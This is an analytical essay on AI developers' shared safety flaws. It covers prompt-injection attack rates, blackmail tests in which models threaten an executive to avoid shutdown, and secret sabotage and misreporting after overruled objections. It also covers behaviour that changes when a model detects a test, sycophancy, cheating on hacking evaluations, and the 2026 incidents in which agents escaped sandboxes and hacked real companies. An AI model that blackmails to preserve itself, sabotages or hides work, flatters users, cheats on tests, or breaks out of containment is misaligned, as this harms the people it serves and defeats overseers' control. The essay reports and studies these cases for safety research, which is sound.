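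Prompt injection became widely known as a danger to AI products in February 2023, when Kai Greshake and colleagues showed that text hidden in a web page could take control of Microsoft's Bing chatbot. Today's language models share this weakness because they take in their user's instructions and the material they read as one stream of text, and can't reliably tell which is which. *InjecAgent* (Zhan, Liang and colleagues, 2024) was an early measurement of how often such attacks work on agents, AI systems that act for their users, for example by sending email or buying things. Planted instructions succeeded against an agent built on GPT-4 24% of the time.

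In December 2025, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned that it may never be possible to eliminate prompt injection. OpenAI wrote the same month that the problem, like scams aimed at people, is unlikely ever to be fully solved. It had already released an agent that could shop online, in July 2025, and a web browser with a built-in agent, in October. In August 2025, Anthropic began a limited trial of its own browser agent and reported that attacks in its tests succeeded 23.6% of the time without new safeguards and 11.2% with them. Both companies publicly acknowledged the flaw and made agents available before it was solved.

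Developers have since published much lower failure rates. OpenAI distinguishes direct attacks, which arrive in the chat itself, from indirect ones, which arrive in outside material such as web pages. Indirect attacks matter most for an agent browsing the web. In August 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed against about 0.05% of direct attacks and 3.77% of indirect ones, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). In October, *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reported scores for the newer GPT-6 Sol that imply failure rates of 0.01% and 2.87%. If OpenAI's tests were equally hard both times, the success rate fell by four-fifths for direct attacks but only about a quarter for indirect ones.

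Developers' models also differ in how well they resist prompt injection. In a three-week contest that Gray Swan ran on 13 leading models, 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts to plant instructions in material that agents would read. An attack succeeded only if it made the agent do something harmful and hide this from its user. Some attacks succeeded against every model, but the success rate was 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

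A low success rate for prompt injection is less reassuring than a low failure rate for a product that fails at random, because one poisoned web page can reach many agents. If 10,000 agents read the page, about 50 would follow its instructions at a success rate of 0.5%, and about 850 at 8.5%. An attacker would also choose the best attack available, while the contest's averages include many weak ones.

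Outsiders have good comparisons of how developers' models handle jailbreaks, but many buyers can ignore them because most jailbreaks don't hurt the customer. Prompt injection can hurt the company that bought the agent, by stealing its data or spending its money. Buyers therefore have a strong reason to prefer a safer product, but developers' disclosures make it hard to tell which one that is. VentureBeat reported that Anthropic had published success rates for four kinds of agent, while OpenAI's document for GPT-5.2 gave benchmark scores without separating them by kind of agent. A later VentureBeat comparison of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta found that their disclosures differed too much for quick comparisons.

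### Has the industry got used to it?

In the essay that Willison discusses, Johann Rehberger argues that "vendors are normalizing trusting LLM output". Companies treat the output of large language models (LLMs) as reliable, he says, although nobody can make the models follow instructions consistently, especially when an attacker is involved. Companies then let that output trigger actions with real consequences, and some stop having a person check it at all. Willison doubts that anyone will care before a damaging attack, which suggests that outside pressure won't stop these companies.

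*The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) reports that since mid-August 2026, Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, has by default used an automatic safety check instead of asking the user for permission. Anthropic hired an outside firm to test the new setting against prompt injection. The firm ran 72 scenarios ten times each, and none of the attacks worked. Rehberger then designed his own attack, which succeeded roughly 60% to 80% of the time in a small sample.

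That could be an example of drift, since a person no longer checks each action and a test made the change look safe. But Anthropic paid for that test, which a company that had stopped thinking about the danger wouldn't do. The test still gave little evidence about how the product would hold up against a skilled attacker targeting it specifically.

Companies can answer Rehberger that they limit the damage from attacks instead of relying on the model to resist every one, an approach the National Cyber Security Centre recommends. An agent that can read a company's email but can't send anything or spend money without approval may still obey a planted instruction, but it can do little damage. This is a real defense, and a developer that uses it properly isn't treating the model as trustworthy. It works less well for agents whose main attraction is that they browse and buy without supervision,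 because removing the need for approval weakens the defense.

They can also point to attacks' falling success rates. The improvement looks real on developers' own tests, and OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that commonly used tests are now too easy for the company's latest models. Models do much worse on harder tests. *ENT-IPI Bench* (Cohen and Simon Segal, 2026) tested eight leading models in 147 office scenarios, and every model failed in most of them. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* reports successful attacks on the leading models of every provider it tested. Both tests come from AI security companies, which have a commercial interest in high failure rates, just as developers have one in low rates. Taken together, the results probably mean that old attacks work less often and that good attackers keep finding new ones.

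The last reply is that developers can fail to solve a problem without ignoring it. OpenAI trained GPT-Red, a model that attacks its other models, to find weaknesses before release. More than 400 outside testers had earlier spent over 5,000 hours attacking GPT-5, according to VentureBeat. These efforts and the public warnings are evidence that developers still notice the danger. They don't rule out normalization, though, because NASA's engineers got used to the damage to the shuttle's seals even while they studied and recorded it.

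On this evidence, Rehberger is more persuasive about what companies allow agents to do than about how seriously they take the flaw. Neither his argument nor the Challenger case shows that sharing the flaw makes things worse. Sharing it most clearly helps developers when people believe that nobody can solve the problem. In the economic model of the two managers, people forgive a common failure more readily when they think the task is very hard, and here a government agency has told them that it is. The agency's warning is probably correct and may make customers more careful, but it can also lead them to excuse the developer whose agents fail 17 times as often as the best ones.

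### First and latest figures

The first and latest figures for each flaw come from tests that used different attacks and definitions of success, so the gap between them doesn't measure progress. The spreads in the two rows also can't be compared with each other.

| Flaw | Widely known as shared | First figure | Latest figure | Spread between developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | July 2023 | One attack succeeded 2% (Claude 2) to 87% (GPT-3.5) of the time | 1.4% (GPT-6.2 Astra) and 5.7% (Gemini 4 Neon) per attempt, chemical weapons, November 2026 (Gray Swan) | $58 to over $14,000 to find a universal jailbreak, July 2026 (Timm and colleagues) |
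| Prompt injection | February 2023 | 24% against a GPT-4 agent, 2024 | 2.87% of indirect attacks on GPT-6 Sol, October 2026 (Cross) | 0.5% to 8.5% of attempts in one contest among 13 models (Gray Swan) |

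## Cheating, blackmail and flattery: test results over time

Jailbreaks and prompt injection need an attacker, but models also misbehave without one. They flatter users, cheat on tasks and, in staged tests, blackmail people. Testers have found each of these habits in several developers' models and published the results by name, so it should be possible to see whether the developers then improved. It is harder to tell why, and the study that came closest to answering this was about an older kind of AI.

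### Three named companies and two others

In 2017 the computer scientists Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three products that guess people's gender from photographs, made by Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company behind Face++. Their audit, Gender Shades, found that all three misclassified fewer than 1% of lighter-skinned men but between 21% and 35% of darker-skinned women. Buolamwini and Gebru sent the companies the results in December 2017 and published them two months later.

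In August 2018 Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini ran the test again, adding Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not named. The table gives the error rates for darker-skinned women from their follow-up study, published in 2019.

| Company | Named in the first audit? | May 2017 | August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
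| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% |

The three named companies had the same flaw, the press had reported it, and all three still fixed much of it within months. Raji and Buolamwini think that naming several companies at once helped. The public can't press companies that auditors don't name, and naming only one puts no pressure on its rivals. A company named alongside its rivals has to worry that one of them will fix the flaw first. This reasoning is almost the reverse of the claim that sharing a flaw lowers the pressure to fix it.

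The weak point is the missing 2017 figures for Amazon and Kairos. To estimate what naming did, one would want

$$\text{effect of naming}=(\text{fall at named companies})-(\text{fall at unnamed companies}).$$

The named companies' error rates fell by an average of 22.5 percentage points. Nobody knows how far the error rates of the other two, Amazon and Kairos, fell. To match that average, Amazon would have had to start at about 54%, which is worse than chance, and Kairos at about 45%. None of the named companies started above 35%, so they probably did improve more than the other two.

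Naming may still not be the reason. Raji and Buolamwini added Amazon because police were using its software and Kairos because it had engaged publicly with the first audit, so the extra companies were not a random sample. The study also compares companies that auditors named with companies they didn't, but the claim is about being named alongside rivals rather than alone. Testing that claim would require a fourth company whose results were published alone.

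This flaw was also attractive to fix, because fixing it gave the companies a more accurate product to sell. They seem to have done so largely by training on more varied photographs. Even so, the companies' own figures could have misled buyers. IBM reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women on its own version of the test, because it counted only the guesses its software was at least 99% confident about.

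Fixing one task did not solve the larger problem. In 2019 a US government study tested 189 face-recognition algorithms on a different task, checking whether two photographs show the same person. Depending on the algorithm, false matches were 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and African American faces as for white ones. Several American cities restricted or banned the technology. In June 2020, during nationwide protests over racism, IBM left the market, and Amazon and Microsoft stopped selling face recognition to the police. Amazon's halt was initially for one year.

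### What a lower failure rate can hide

Testers now usually name every leading developer they test, which leaves no unnamed group for comparison. They could create one by testing every developer and choosing at random whose results to publish first. If the developers in the first batch improved faster over the next six months, publicity would be a likely cause. With only six or eight developers, the result would be rough, and the testers would have to withhold any bad results about the others for those six months.

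Without such a group, it is hard to tell why a failure rate fell. Developers replace their models every few months, and a new model may behave better because of a change its developer made for some other purpose. The developer may have started fixing the flaw before anyone published it. Or the published test may be in the new model's training data, in which case the model may do better on that test without behaving better elsewhere.

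The way testers find failures can also make a new model look safer than it is. Suppose a tester tries 100 scenarios on a model, sees it misbehave in five, and publishes one of the five. The next model also misbehaves in five of the 100, but in a different five. It will pass the published test, although it is no safer than the old one.

### Blackmail in sixteen models

In May 2025 Anthropic disclosed that Claude Opus 4 had tried to blackmail a supervisor in a simulation, and for about a month the story was about Claude. In June, Anthropic published results for 16 models from several developers. This resembles the invented case of the March and April reports, except that Anthropic, the first developer implicated, wrote both reports.

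In the test described in Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment*, the model works as an email agent at a fictional company, with instructions to serve American interests. From the emails it learns that the company is changing direction, that an executive named Kyle will shut the model down that afternoon and replace it, and that Kyle is having an affair. The researchers removed the honest ways to prevent the shutdown. For example, colleagues have already failed to change Kyle's mind, and nobody above him can be reached in time. The researchers ran the scenario 100 times on each model.

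| Developer | Models tested | Lowest blackmail rate | Highest blackmail rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 7 | 10% (Claude Haiku 3.5) | 96% (Claude Opus 4) |
| Google | 2 | 95% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 96% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) |
| OpenAI | 3 | 15% (GPT-4o) | 80% (GPT-4.1) |
| xAI | 1 | 80% (Grok 3 Beta) | |
| DeepSeek | 1 | 79% (DeepSeek-R1) | |
| Alibaba | 1 | 9% (Qwen3-235B) | |
| Meta | 1 | 0% (Llama 4 Maverick) | |

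A small addition to the instructions raised Llama 4 Maverick's rate to 12%. When the researchers removed both the threat of replacement and the conflict over goals, no model misbehaved.

"This behavior isn't specific to Claude," Anthropic wrote, and Fortune (2025) quoted the researchers as saying it was "not a quirk of any particular company's approach". Willison, in *Agentic Misalignment*, also noticed this emphasis and remarked on how much media attention the original blackmail story had attracted. Anthropic had a good scientific reason to test other models, since a failure in one might be a fluke, but it also had an obvious interest in the answer. The chart at the top of its report shows five models from five developers, all at 79% or more. The full chart, much further down, includes four models at 15% or less, one of them Anthropic's. Readers who stopped at the first chart would have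 thought every developer was about equally bad.

Anthropic seems to have kept working on the blackmail problem after June, even though the news that other companies' models shared it could have eased the pressure. *Teaching Claude why*, which Anthropic published in 2026, reports that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, has blackmailed anyone in this test. But the press had tied the blackmail story to Claude, so the news about other companies may have done little for Anthropic's reputation. Anthropic also employs people to find and remove this kind of behavior, and they may have been working on it regardless of the headlines.

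### Better behavior or better guessing

A model that realizes it is being tested may behave well for that reason alone. Anthropic checked this in 2025 by telling Claude Opus 4 to decide first whether the scenario was real. The model blackmailed Kyle 55.1% of the time when it concluded that the scenario was real, and 6.5% of the time when it concluded that it was in a test.

Newer models voice this suspicion more often. ARI's *AI safety research highlights of 2025* reports that in scenarios built by the testing company Apollo Research, Claude Sonnet 4.5 clearly said that it was being evaluated 58% of the time, compared with 22% for the earlier Claude Opus 4.1. If $q$ is the share of runs in which a model thinks it is in a test, and it otherwise behaves just as Opus 4 did, its blackmail rate will be

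$$0.551\,(1-q)+0.065\,q.$$

Raising $q$, how often the model thinks it is in a test, from 22% to 58% lowers the blackmail rate from 44% to 27%, with no change in how the model behaves when it believes the situation is real. These numbers come from different models and different tests, so this is only an illustration. By the same calculation, a model that always thought it was in a test would still blackmail Kyle 6.5% of the time. If Anthropic's newer models really never do it, spotting the test more often can't be the whole explanation, unless they also react to that suspicion differently from Opus 4.

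Anthropic's researchers looked for more direct evidence by suppressing the internal activity in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that tracks whether a situation seems fake. In some cases the model then misbehaved more, so part of its improvement seems to have depended on recognizing tests. But Anthropic says it got much of the later improvement by training Claude on ethical dilemmas that look nothing like the blackmail scenario. Memorizing the test can't easily explain that improvement, although Anthropic had released the test's code and the story had been widely reported.

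More than one company has this problem. OpenAI has said that its newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers, according to a headline on the *AI safety* page of the news site AIAIAI.FYI.

Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, replaced the old scenario with new ones. In one, the model is a research agent at an AI company whose bosses have overruled its ethical objection to an experiment. The researchers ran this scenario 20 times on each of 12 models. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 runs and hid what it had done in 11 of them. In one run, it replaced the key data with zeros, reported that everything had gone well, and admitted the change only when asked directly. Kimi K2.6 interfered secretly once. The other ten models never interfered secretly in 200 runs, though all of them sometimes blocked or changed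 the experiment without permission and told the team.

Secret sabotage in this scenario therefore came mostly from one model, although openly overriding the humans was a problem the models shared. Recognizing the test didn't explain the sabotage either. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote that the situation might be a test in 12 of its 20 runs. It secretly sabotaged the experiment in seven of those 12 runs and in four of the other eight.

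These results are not a fair ranking of the models. Lynch and colleagues developed the scenario by trying versions of it mainly on Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so other models might fail in versions that nobody wrote. Some of the researchers also work for Anthropic, which competes with most of the companies whose models they tested. But the study illustrates the earlier point about published scenarios, since Anthropic could report large gains on the 2025 test while its own researchers were finding new kinds of misconduct in other simulations.

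### A flaw that users like

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter its user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. It got wide attention as one company's problem in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o flatter users. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models that summer, and by August their published results had made it clear that the flaw was shared. eWeek's *OpenAI and Anthropic Stress-Tested Each Other's AI* reports that OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, while Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Anthropic concluded that every model from both companies except o3 was sycophantic to some degree. Its researchers warned that the science behind such tests was "new and far from mature".

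The exception means that OpenAI already had one model that did better than the rest, so the company could hardly say that nobody knew how to build one.

In a study released in October 2025, Myra Cheng and colleagues compared 11 models with people. The models endorsed what users had done about 50% more often than humans did, even when users described deceiving or manipulating someone. In experiments with about 1,600 participants, flattering answers made people more convinced that they were right in a quarrel and less willing to make peace. Participants also rated the flattering answers as better and had more trust in the models that gave them.

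That last result is a bigger obstacle to fixing sycophancy than the fact that developers share the flaw. In the most hopeful case of the earlier five-developer example, buyers reward the developer that beats its rivals. But a developer that makes its model franker while its rivals' models keep flattering users could lose customers, and it would face much the same problem if it had been the only one with the flaw. Pressure to fix it would have to come from people who don't choose a chatbot by how pleasant it is, such as regulators, courts or companies buying AI for their staff.

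Tests since then have given conflicting results on whether sycophancy has decreased. On OpenAI's test, listed in Wizwand's *Sycophancy Evaluation on Offline Evaluation Set*, GPT-4o scored 14.5 for sycophancy and two versions of GPT-5 scored 5.2 and 4. But Wizwand's *Sycophancy detection on SYCON-Bench raw n=100* shows sycophancy rates rising from 34% for GPT-4o to 48% for GPT-4.1 and 53% for GPT-5.2. Gemini 3 Flash had the highest rate of the models shown, at 68%. With 100 cases per model, chance would rarely produce a gap as large as the one between GPT-4o and GPT-5.2.

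Both could be right, since a model can learn to stop praising bad ideas and still give in when a user keeps arguing. Scores also depend on small details in the questions. VentureBeat reported that in an earlier benchmark by Cheng and colleagues, models were more sycophantic to people who mentioned a boyfriend or husband than to those who mentioned a girlfriend or wife. A developer that designs its own test can also train its model against the kind of flattery the developer has thought of.

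Differences between developers are easier to find than a trend. The Decoder described Spiral-Bench, a 2025 test that puts models through 30 simulated conversations with an impressionable user who may be drifting into delusion. GPT-5 and o3 scored more than 86 for safety, and a version of DeepSeek-R1 scored 22.4. The tracker that Gray Swan launched in December 2026 puts sycophancy at 17.0% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen, which Google released the month before. That figure isn't comparable with the older scores because it comes from a different test.

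### Five models that cheated

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that every model it had tested for cheating had tried to cheat. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as reaching a goal by a shortcut outside the task or against its rules. The tasks were hacking exercises in which the model had to find a hidden string of text. Without being prompted to cheat, some models searched the internet for the answer, and others attacked the computer running the test.

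The institute charted the rates, and *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) gives the numbers, which are based on 475 runs of each model.

| Model | Developer | Runs with attempted cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | 7.8% |

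All five models cheated, but they come from only two companies, and both Anthropic models cheated less often than all three of OpenAI's. With 475 runs, the margin of error is about 3 percentage points at the top of the table and 2.4 at the bottom, so the rates for GPT-5.4 and Mythos Preview probably do differ, but those of neighboring models may not. The true rates could all be higher, because AISI used another AI model to search the records and it may have missed some cases.

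AISI found no clear link between how capable a model was and how often it cheated. It thinks training methods explain much of the difference between models, which would mean developers have some control over how often their models cheat. It also warned that the behavior may not be easy to train away, since people had been reporting it in frontier models for more than a year. When asked afterwards, the models described their own cheating as wrong less than half the time.

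A larger test suggests that the flaw is widespread. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) ran 22 models on 23 hacking tasks for the security company Dreadnode, and all but one of the models cheated. Without a warning against cheating, models passed 41.5% of the time but solved only 26.1% of the tasks honestly. Cheating can therefore make a model look more capable than it is. Unlike a jailbreak, it can help the developer's reputation as well as hurt it, at least until someone reads the records. Kouremetis notes that Anthropic's safety document for Claude Opus 4.6 reported a pass rate of nearly 100% on the same family of tasks without an audit for cheating.

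Kouremetis found cheating in about a third of runs, but earlier figures had been far lower. NIST, the US standards agency, had searched its records of these tasks and found three cases for GPT-5, one for o3 and none for the other models, which came to 0.3% of the records. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because NIST counted only solutions that models had found online, while Kouremetis also counted other tricks and had every record audited individually, which would turn up more cases. Some of the increase may still be real. Lawrence Chan, formerly of the testing organization METR, says in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* that models are starting to cheat more and to learn when someone is evaluating them.

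Cheating also has a partial remedy that any user can apply. When Kouremetis gave the models a stern warning that listed the forbidden shortcuts, the cheating rate fell from 33.0% to 8.5%. However, eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and the warnings made four models cheat more.

AISI's report contains no reply from OpenAI or Anthropic, and no one seems to have published a repeat of the same tasks on newer models by early December. Both companies had reasons to work on reducing cheating regardless of their rivals. They use their own models to write code and do research, so a model that fakes its results harms them directly. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) adds that Anthropic published research in August in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to more serious misconduct.

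### From 0.8% to 62.8%

Gray Swan's December tracker is the closest thing to a follow-up, although it uses different tasks. It measures reward hacking, which is when a model satisfies whatever scores its work without doing the work properly, or does something it shouldn't to get the work done. Faisal gives the example of an agent that was asked to free up space on a shared system, deleted a large file another team was still using, and didn't report it. Each model went through 25 scenarios several times.

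| Models | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 models (Google) | 8.0% to 19.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Four models that anyone can download | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (SpaceXAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

In July the highest cheating rate was less than twice the lowest. In December it was nearly 80 times the lowest, largely because Gray Swan tested many more companies. Press coverage also changed. Constantin's July headline was that every model cheated, while in December Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, led with how much less the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models cheat. A developer at the bottom of this table can still say that everyone's models cheat,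 but it will have trouble persuading a customer who has seen these rates.

The tracker also lets us compare a few older and newer models on the same test. Anthropic's rate fell from 14.1% for Opus 5 to 4.1% for Opus 5.5. Google's fell from 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash to no more than 19.5% for the Gemini 4 models, though the Google models may not be the same kind of product. Gray Swan gives a range of 1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5, so small differences among the top models mean little, but the larger drops look real. The tracker can't have caused them, because Gray Swan launched it on December 1, after the developers had released these models. The drops might have been partly due to AISI's July report, the August research, the year of earlier complaints or the developers' own trouble with models that cheat.

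Gray Swan says that it pays for its public tests itself, but it also sells private ones to AI developers. One of its founders, Zico Kolter, joined OpenAI's board in 2024, which matters when OpenAI's models come first. The ranking doesn't favor OpenAI and Anthropic on everything, since Google's newest models were among the strongest at resisting prompt injection. A company choosing an agent to read outside email might reasonably prefer one of them. The cheating scores matter more for a company that can't easily check an agent's work.

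## The 2026 escapes from test environments, and failures at single companies

Between July and September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google each admitted that their agents had broken into other organizations' computers during tests. The admissions came one at a time, so they offer a rough check on whether sharing a flaw reduces blame. If it does, the last company to admit the flaw should have received less blame than the first.

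All the incidents happened during tests of how well a model can hack. Testers usually run these tests in a sandbox, a set of computers sealed off from the internet, and switch off the safeguards that stop customers from using the model for attacks. A common task, as in the UK AI Security Institute's tests for cheating, is to find a hidden piece of text, for example on a fictional company's computers.

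### OpenAI and Hugging Face

On July 16, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, announced that an AI agent had broken into its systems. The company didn't know whose agent it was and had reported the attack to the police, according to Booth's *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (2026). On July 21, OpenAI (2026) revealed that its own models were responsible and called the attack "an unprecedented cyber incident". The models had been taking a hacking test. They escaped from the sandbox through a weakness nobody knew about, then broke into Hugging Face to steal the test answers.

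In its later technical report, OpenAI says the break-in took place from July 11 to 13. It noticed suspicious activity on its network on July 19, connected this to Hugging Face on July 20, and disclosed the incident publicly the next day. It tightened the controls on its research computers, although this slowed its research, and shut down the unreleased prototype that had done most of the hacking. It also asked two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to assess how the models had behaved. Its longer-term plan covers containment, monitoring, alignment and incident response.

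OpenAI had missed earlier warnings. In late May, one of its teams saw agents leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet without permission. On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and the staff on call traced it to a hacking test but said the test didn't need to stop. On July 5, staff found that agents had taken control of a piece of internal software, so they took the software offline and blocked the weak points. Hacking tests resumed on July 7, and by the next day agents had reached the internet again. OpenAI accepts that, in hindsight, some of these signs could have led it to act sooner.

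This looks a lot like the history of the shuttle's O-rings, in which engineers noticed each problem, dealt with it and carried on. No rival had yet disclosed anything similar, so OpenAI's staff got used to the warnings without the reassurance that other companies had the same problem.

### One contractor's mistake

OpenAI's news prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic began checking on July 23, found signs of trouble and stopped all its hacking tests the same day. By July 24 it had found three incidents, the earliest from April, in which Claude models had broken into real organizations' systems. It reported them on July 30 in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

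These models hadn't needed to escape, because Irregular, a contractor that tests AI models, had mistakenly left its test environment connected to the internet. Neither company had noticed. Anthropic had told Claude that it was offline in a simulation, so Claude at first took the real systems for part of the exercise. Claude Opus 4.7 later recognized that its target was real and kept attacking. Claude Mythos 5 suspected that it was on the real internet but convinced itself that it wasn't. The newest, an unreleased research model, stopped once it concluded that the target was real.

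On August 4, OpenAI disclosed an incident of its own from Irregular's tests, which Irregular had reported to it on July 29. A model had broken into a real website because the site shared its name with the test's invented target. OpenAI (2026) treated the case as separate from the Hugging Face attack and promised to review how it works with outside testers.

Meta followed on August 5. It blamed a "misconfiguration by Irregular" and said its model had exploited a weakness "in a manner similar to previously reported instances with other companies", according to Claims Journal's *Meta AI Model Hacks Another Company During Testing* (2026). Meta said it was investigating. Irregular said the cause was the "exact same" fault that Anthropic had already disclosed, and that it had no open issues left. Meta may not have volunteered the news, because Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During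 Cybersecurity Testing* got the story from unnamed sources. Mann also reported that the model had changed the other company's systems.

Google's case was the last to become public. On September 18 the Wall Street Journal reported that Gemini had broken into three companies in May, and Google confirmed it the same day. Irregular said it had told all the developers concerned in late July. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Google had contacted the three companies and worked with Irregular on changes to its tests. Heather Adkins, Google's security vice president, said the company hadn't told the public because "the model acted appropriately". *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (Kerns, 2026) reports that Gemini apparently recognized it was in the wrong systems and took no information.

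| Developer and test | When it happened | When the developer knew | Public disclosure | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, its own test | July 11–13 | July 20 | July 21 | 1 day |
| Anthropic, Irregular's test | From April | July 24 | July 30 | 6 days |
| OpenAI, Irregular's test | Not stated | July 29 | August 4 | 6 days |
| Meta, Irregular's test | Not stated | Late July | August 5 | 1–2 weeks |
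| Google, Irregular's test | May | Late July | September 18, after a press report | About 7 weeks |

Another incident belongs to neither group. In a late July test, AISI deliberately gave agents internet access but didn't tell them clearly how they could use it. The agents took 19 unauthorized actions, including creating fake identities and sending deceptive emails. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

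### How much of the flaw the developers shared

In its advice on the disclosures up to August 4, the law firm Lowenstein Sandler warns against treating the failures at the four companies as the same, because they had different causes and companies would end up fixing the wrong thing. OpenAI needed a stronger sandbox after the Hugging Face attack, while the developers that used Irregular needed someone to check whether the sandbox was connected to the internet.

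In the economic model, Ann's failure helps Ben's reputation much less if both carelessly relied on the same bad newsletter. Irregular's test environment was a similar shared source. Four developers failed together because they had hired the same contractor, so their failures are little evidence of how hard it is to keep a model contained. Anthropic admitted that either company could have caught the fault by checking for internet access before the tests or watching them as they ran. An observer who knew this would have little reason to excuse any of the four.

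The models' tendency to attack is closer to a shared flaw, since models from all four developers broke into systems outside the test when they had a way onto the internet. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) asks whether the leading developers have all passed the same threshold of capability. If they have, better contractors will not be enough to prevent more of these attacks.

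Outsiders would struggle to rank developers on this flaw. Anthropic found its three incidents in six of 141,006 test runs, or about one run in 23,500. By the formula used earlier for the five-developer example, a tester would need about 550,000 runs on each model to have an 80% chance of telling that rate from one twice as high. Since customers can't compare such rates in practice, they have to judge a developer by what it says and does after an incident, and the four companies' responses differed a great deal.

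### Calmer headlines

Some press coverage became calmer. In July, Booth reported that observers saw the Hugging Face attack as the first real case of an AI escaping its developer's control, and that many people were calling it a "warning shot". Willison (2026) called it "science fiction that happened". By August 5, Willison was introducing OpenAI's next disclosure with "And another one" and had created a blog tag for accidental cyberattacks. Maundrill (2026), in *Meta Joins OpenAI and Anthropic in Reporting AI Exploit Incident*, presented Meta's case as the latest in a series. After Google's incident, Kerns blamed human error, and O'Brien's *Have we crossed the AI Rubicon?* (2026) attributed the incidents to "evaluation flaws, not rogue models".

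That is roughly what the claim predicts, but there are other explanations. Both of Willison's posts were about OpenAI, so he may have been reacting to repetition, as people did in the experiments on repeated wrongdoing, rather than to rivals' failures. The later incidents were also less alarming. Gemini used access that had been left open and reportedly took nothing, while OpenAI's models had broken out of a sandbox and into a company's main systems. A fair journalist would have covered the incidents differently even if no other developer had been involved.

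Axios covered the OpenAI, Anthropic and Google cases, so its headlines can be compared. In July it published *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) and *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). In September it used the word "mishap" for Google in the headline meant for sharing, but the headline on the article itself, "Google's AI hacked three companies in testing", was at least as blunt as the July ones. Geller's (2026) headline, *Google AI models broke out of sandbox, hacked three companies*, was harsher on Google than the facts warranted, since Irregular had left the way out open.

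### What happened to each company

Officials kept responding as more companies disclosed incidents. A group of Republican state attorneys general asked OpenAI to preserve its documents about the Hugging Face attack. Meta was the third developer to disclose an incident, and within days the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) sent it a letter questioning its containment, its monitoring and how it decides to reduce safeguards for tests. Meta had pointed to Irregular's mistake and to similar cases at other companies. The senator's office mentioned Irregular's mistake in the letter but still asked about Meta's own safeguards.

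The incidents also hurt the industry as a whole. CTech's *OpenAI uncovers more rogue AI incidents as scrutiny of frontier models intensifies* reports that Anthropic's disclosure added to calls for mandatory safety tests and tighter regulation. The Star's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI models involved in more security incidents* (2026) describes growing concern that AI providers in general can't fully control what they build. According to the AI Safety Newsletter, members of Congress demanded urgent action to prevent more incidents. In the week of Meta's disclosure, the White House invited Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to discuss a voluntary framework for testing models' hacking abilities. The White House had already finalized the framework, so the incidents can't have been the only reason for the meeting, but it treated the developers as a group.

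Some prominent people in AI also argued that development should slow down until safeguards improve. Members of Anthropic's leadership and many of its employees signed a letter calling for more coordination on the pace of development. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on August 31, Anthropic said the world would benefit from a lawful and verifiable way for the whole industry to do this "as soon as possible". A company that felt safer because its rivals had failed too would have little reason to ask for this. But a developer loses less from a slowdown that binds everyone than from slowing down alone, and it gives up very little by asking for one.

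The strongest official response may still be coming. Bloomberg reported on December 4 that the European Commission plans to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, possibly within the month. The Next Web had reported in October that the Commission was asking both companies how they test and contain their models. Some lawyers think a research exemption puts these tests outside the law, so the investigations may lead to no action. Still, the Commission is pursuing two developers even though several had the same problem.

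Bloomberg's report concerned OpenAI and Anthropic, not Meta or Google. The later companies could have been held less accountable, as the claim predicts. The first two may also have had more failures to explain, since their models were involved in AISI's test as well as Irregular's, and OpenAI's had attacked Hugging Face. A less comfortable possibility is that they drew attention by publishing more. Anthropic published a detailed account of three incidents, including ones that two of the victims hadn't noticed, while Google said nothing until a newspaper found out.

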